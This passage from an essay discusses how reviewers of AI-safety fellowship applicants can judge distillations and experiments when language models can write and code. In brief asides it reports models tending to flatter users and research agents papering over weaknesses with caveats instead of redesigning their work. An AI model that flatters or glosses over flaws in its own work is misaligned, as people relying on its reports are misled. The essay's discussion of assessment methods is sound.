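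Before ChatGPT, the average proposal in the study had 89 words and took a minute and a half, so it mainly showed that the worker had made some effort. A 3,000-word distillation, by contrast, contains claims that a specialist can check. The study is good evidence that reviewers should stop treating polish and apparent effort as signs of ability, but it is much weaker evidence about a post whose examples a reviewer has checked.

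### How institutions have responded

arXiv restricted one kind of expository writing in October 2025. It announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review at a journal or conference. 404 Media quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers fast and easy to write, "especially papers not introducing new research results". The section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. According to arXiv, the rules had not changed much, since moderators had only ever accepted such articles at their discretion.

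Most distillers publish on forums, so arXiv's rule affects few of them directly. But its moderators had the same problem as a mentor with hundreds of applications. They didn't have the capacity to pick out the thoughtful pieces, so they left that work to journals and conferences. In May 2026, ETV Bharat (2026) reported that arXiv would also ban authors for a year if there was incontrovertible evidence, such as invented references or leftover chatbot instructions, that they had not checked text from a model. This punishes carelessness, so it is unlikely to catch somebody who tidies up a model's explanation without understanding it.

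LessWrong's 2026 policy, set out in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, covers distillations. Writers must put any text that a model wrote or substantially edited in a block that names the model, even if a person has revised the model's draft. Software scans posts for undeclared machine writing and automatically rejects those that score too high, including posts by established users. A newcomer's first post is also unlikely to be approved if it consists mostly of these labelled blocks.

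The moderators' main reason is that readers take a post as testimony about what its writer thinks. If a reader asks the writer why she is so confident about a claim, she may have to admit that a model chose the wording and that she isn't confident at all. One moderator cared more about writers vouching that each statement is worth reading. A commenter said that writing something yourself is a "proof-of-work" and that using a model weakens or destroys it.

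The policy exempts light editing, code, and any facts, arguments and examples that a writer developed with a model's help but put in her own words. This is sensible for a forum, but it means a distiller can get every difficult idea in her post from a model and still follow the rules. A mentor therefore can't assume that a LessWrong post contains its writer's own thinking.

Nanda objected that the policy, read strictly, would cover four of his widely read posts, including his guide for newcomers. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to a model with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. LessWrong's staff replied that the posts were fine, and their detector had scored all four at zero. No one doubted Nanda's knowledge, and the posts expressed his views.

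Even an accurate detector of machine-written text can't show whether a writer understands the subject. The company behind Pangram, a widely used detector, claims that it wrongly flags 0.0041% of human text and misses 0.34% of machine text (Ronacher 2026, *Interpreting Pangram*). Ronacher also warns that people who use a model only as a writing assistant often find their posts labelled as entirely machine-written. A detector could therefore flag someone who understands a theorem perfectly but wanted help with her English, and pass someone who paraphrased a model's explanation by hand.

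Reviewers have met the problem in tests as well as portfolios. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools on its research-taste test and labelled them "Cheated" instead of giving them a grade. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 of people with the top grade, but streams ranked only three of them, compared with nearly half of the top group. Mentors apparently disregarded their scores. MATS does not say how it caught them. High scores may have attracted suspicion in the first place, and other people may have cheated undetected.

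### Whether readers still need distillations

In his September 2025 advice, Nanda assumes that newcomers will read most papers with a language model's help. He suggests giving the model the whole paper, asking for a summary and then asking questions. For the few papers that matter most, he tells newcomers to read them in full and keep the chat open for when they get confused. Readers who worry about mistakes can ask for supporting quotations and check them, or have a second model criticise the first one's answer. He admits that he often skips these checks because the best models had become fairly reliable. He expected the advice to go out of date quickly.

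A language model can answer a reader's questions, which a written explanation can't. It can also rewrite a result for an economics student and again for someone who avoids mathematics. A distillation that only restates a clear paper in simpler words has therefore lost most of its purpose, since any reader can get that from a model in a minute, at the right level.

Readers still need help with things that aren't in the paper. A newcomer may not know which of a hundred forum posts is worth reading, or that researchers have abandoned the idea in one of them. A model can search for this information, but it can't report a conversation that nobody wrote down. Wentworth's adjunct distillers write up those conversations.

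A published explanation is also easier to correct. Suppose a model gets a crucial step wrong in 5% of its explanations, and 1,000 people each ask for one. About 50 of them will be misled in private conversations, where nobody else can spot the mistake. A distillation with the same mistake misleads everyone at first, but one knowledgeable commenter can correct it for all later readers. This favours distillations that explain difficult work and have active readers, since a mistake in a post that nobody comments on is unlikely to be corrected.

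Models can also make a poor explanation look finished. A LessWrong user commenting on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* had dictated two thirds of a long series of posts and had Claude clean up the transcripts. At first he thought the results were as good as his normal writing, but he later found them "basically useless" and rewrote almost every sentence by hand. He realised that he had been reading them as explanations for the person he was three months earlier, and that hardly anyone else would be able to follow them. He mostly blamed his dictation, which had left too much out. This is the curse of knowledge again, and the clean prose may have made it harder to notice.

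Newcomers can still learn by explaining, even if fewer readers need distillations. Nanda recommends that they summarise a paper to a model in their own words and ask what they got wrong. He suggests pretending that someone else wrote the summary, because models tend to flatter. Summarising papers this way keeps much of the benefit of writing a distillation, which newcomers lose if they have the model write the explanation. But they will have nothing to show a reviewer unless they keep a record of the exchange.

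### Experiments have become cheaper too

Coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs by themselves, undermine the argument that reviewers should now rely on experiments because a model can write prose but somebody still has to do the research.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how much of a research project AI agents can do. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Because neither paper was public, the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to powerful computers. An author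 of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed crashed machines and produced code that reproduced every result. The researchers had to repair only one fault, in the software that ran the agents. Before the study, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

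Both reviewers still rejected the papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those the original researchers had tried first, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents spent less than half of their budgets for model usage. When automated reviews identified basic weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the work. One reviewer complained that an agent had tried a few methods without success and concluded that no method of that kind could work.

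The agents also explained their work badly. Kirgis and colleagues found the first versions of the papers inscrutable and asked for more accessible ones, but the reviewers still gave the final papers 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity. One reviewer called the prose "dense and heavily hedged". This suggests that a model has trouble explaining research when nobody has yet worked out what matters in it. It doesn't mean that models write poor distillations, because a finished, well-written paper is easier to explain than a failed project.

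Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and had co-authored the study. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol led to similar problems. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. Their results apply to agents in mid-2026 and may soon be out of date.

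More importantly for reviewers of newcomers, the agents failed by the standard of a top conference, which few applicants to a first fellowship meet either. These applicants are more likely to have reimplemented a paper or tried a small extension. Kirgis and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to incremental questions that need less creativity, so an agent may well be able to do such work.

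Suppose that 50% of able applicants and 5% of the others could complete a competent small experiment without a coding agent, and that 90% of able applicants and 45% of the others can with one. The likelihood ratio drops from 10 to 2. If a reviewer initially thinks an applicant has a 20% chance of being able, a competent experiment would once have raised that estimate to 71%, but now raises it only to 33%. The corresponding figures for the distillation were 60% and 27%. On these invented numbers, the experiment is still slightly better evidence than the distillation, but both have lost most of their value.

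arXiv is receiving more papers of every kind. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The previous doubling took about eight years. Boboris says AI tools are helping to drive the increase by making parts of research easier. On 1 October 2026, arXiv introduced a new limit on how often people can submit, for all authors and all subjects, while it decides what to do. A year earlier, it had restricted only papers without new results.

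Now that engineering takes less effort, some arguments for preferring empirical work have weakened more than others. Working code used to show that an applicant could program, but it no longer does so reliably. The agents failed mostly in their choices, such as which idea to pursue and what evidence would settle it, so choices like these are still evidence of ability if the applicant made them. An agent could have carried out Hanna's three training runs, so a reviewer should now give her more credit for investigating the grading instructions than for the runs. An agent might have helped with that investigation too. In one project in Kirgis and colleagues' study, a result seemed to overturn the main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found its own mistake.

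### Checks that still work

Whether an applicant understands a piece usually matters more than who produced it. Researchers use language models every day, so a test that forbids them may be less like the job, and an applicant who used one well hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

#### Live questioning

Talking to the applicant tests understanding most directly. A LessWrong commenter proposed that writers should be able to defend each claim without a language model's help, and a reviewer can ask an applicant to do so. For a distillation of the cheating paper, she might ask what the writer would expect to happen if, halfway through training, the model could no longer pass the programming tasks by cheating. She might also ask which example the writer considered and rejected. A person who only supervised the wording will struggle to answer.

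Suppose 85% of able applicants and 15% of the others do well in a 15-minute conversation. Doing well then has a likelihood ratio of about 5.7, which would raise a 20% estimate that an applicant is able to 59%. A good post with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the estimate further, to 68%, if the two kinds of evidence are independent. Most of the increase comes from the conversation, and the post mainly gives the reviewer something to ask about.

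Questioning takes time, though, so it suits only a shortlist. Fifteen minutes with each of the 804 people who reached mentor review at MATS in summer 2026 would have taken about 200 hours. Questioning also disadvantages people who are nervous or speaking a second language, and on a video call an applicant can read a model's answers off the screen. Meeting in person prevents this. If that isn't possible, the reviewer can share a diagram and ask the applicant to change it while talking.

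#### Drafts and errors

LessWrong's editor saves earlier versions of a post automatically, and a programmer's repository records every change to the code. These records can show an explanation developing over several weeks. But an applicant who knows that reviewers look at them can easily fake them by pasting in a model's text a paragraph at a time.

Galdin and Silbert found that the time workers spent on an application still predicted good work after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that employers would benefit from seeing that time. But it may have stayed informative because employers couldn't see it. If they began to reward long application times, workers could just leave the page open.

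An account of specific mistakes is more useful. A distiller might write that she first thought the deceptive answers came from confused grading, explain which passage changed her mind, and link to her dated comment asking about it. A model could invent such a story, but it couldn't easily invent the replies other people posted at the time. The reviewer can also ask about the mistake in an interview.

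#### Confirmation by the source's author

A paper's author can quickly tell whether an explanation of it is right, but a language model could also have written an accurate one. An author who has discussed the work with the distiller knows more, and can say that the distiller noticed a missing assumption or asked a question that led to a new experiment. A reviewer should ask the author for a specific example like these and give little weight to general praise.

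Authors have limited time too. If a popular paper attracts 60 distillations and its author spends half an hour on each, that is 30 hours of unpaid work. Applicants who choose less well-known sources are more likely to get a reply and to write about work that lacks a good explanation.

#### Predictions

Understanding a paper should help someone predict what happens in a new case. An applicant can publish a prediction, with a probability and reasons, before anyone runs the experiment, and readers can check it later. If Ruth had given a probability for the result of the experiment she proposed, anyone who ran it could have scored her prediction.

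Mentors can do this faster with unpublished results, much as Kirgis and colleagues did with their agents. If a mentor describes ten experiments and asks whether each measurement went up or down, someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right, compared with 68% for someone who is right 80% of the time on each question. A score of eight or more would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 12.

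That figure assumes that applicants answer unaided. If a model is right 70% of the time, an applicant who copies its answers has a 38% chance of getting at least eight right, and the ratio falls to 1.8. A model could plausibly do that well, because the agents' first ideas in Kirgis and colleagues' study resembled the experts' own. The mentor should therefore ask for the predictions and the reasons for them in person, and follow up on any predictions that turned out wrong.
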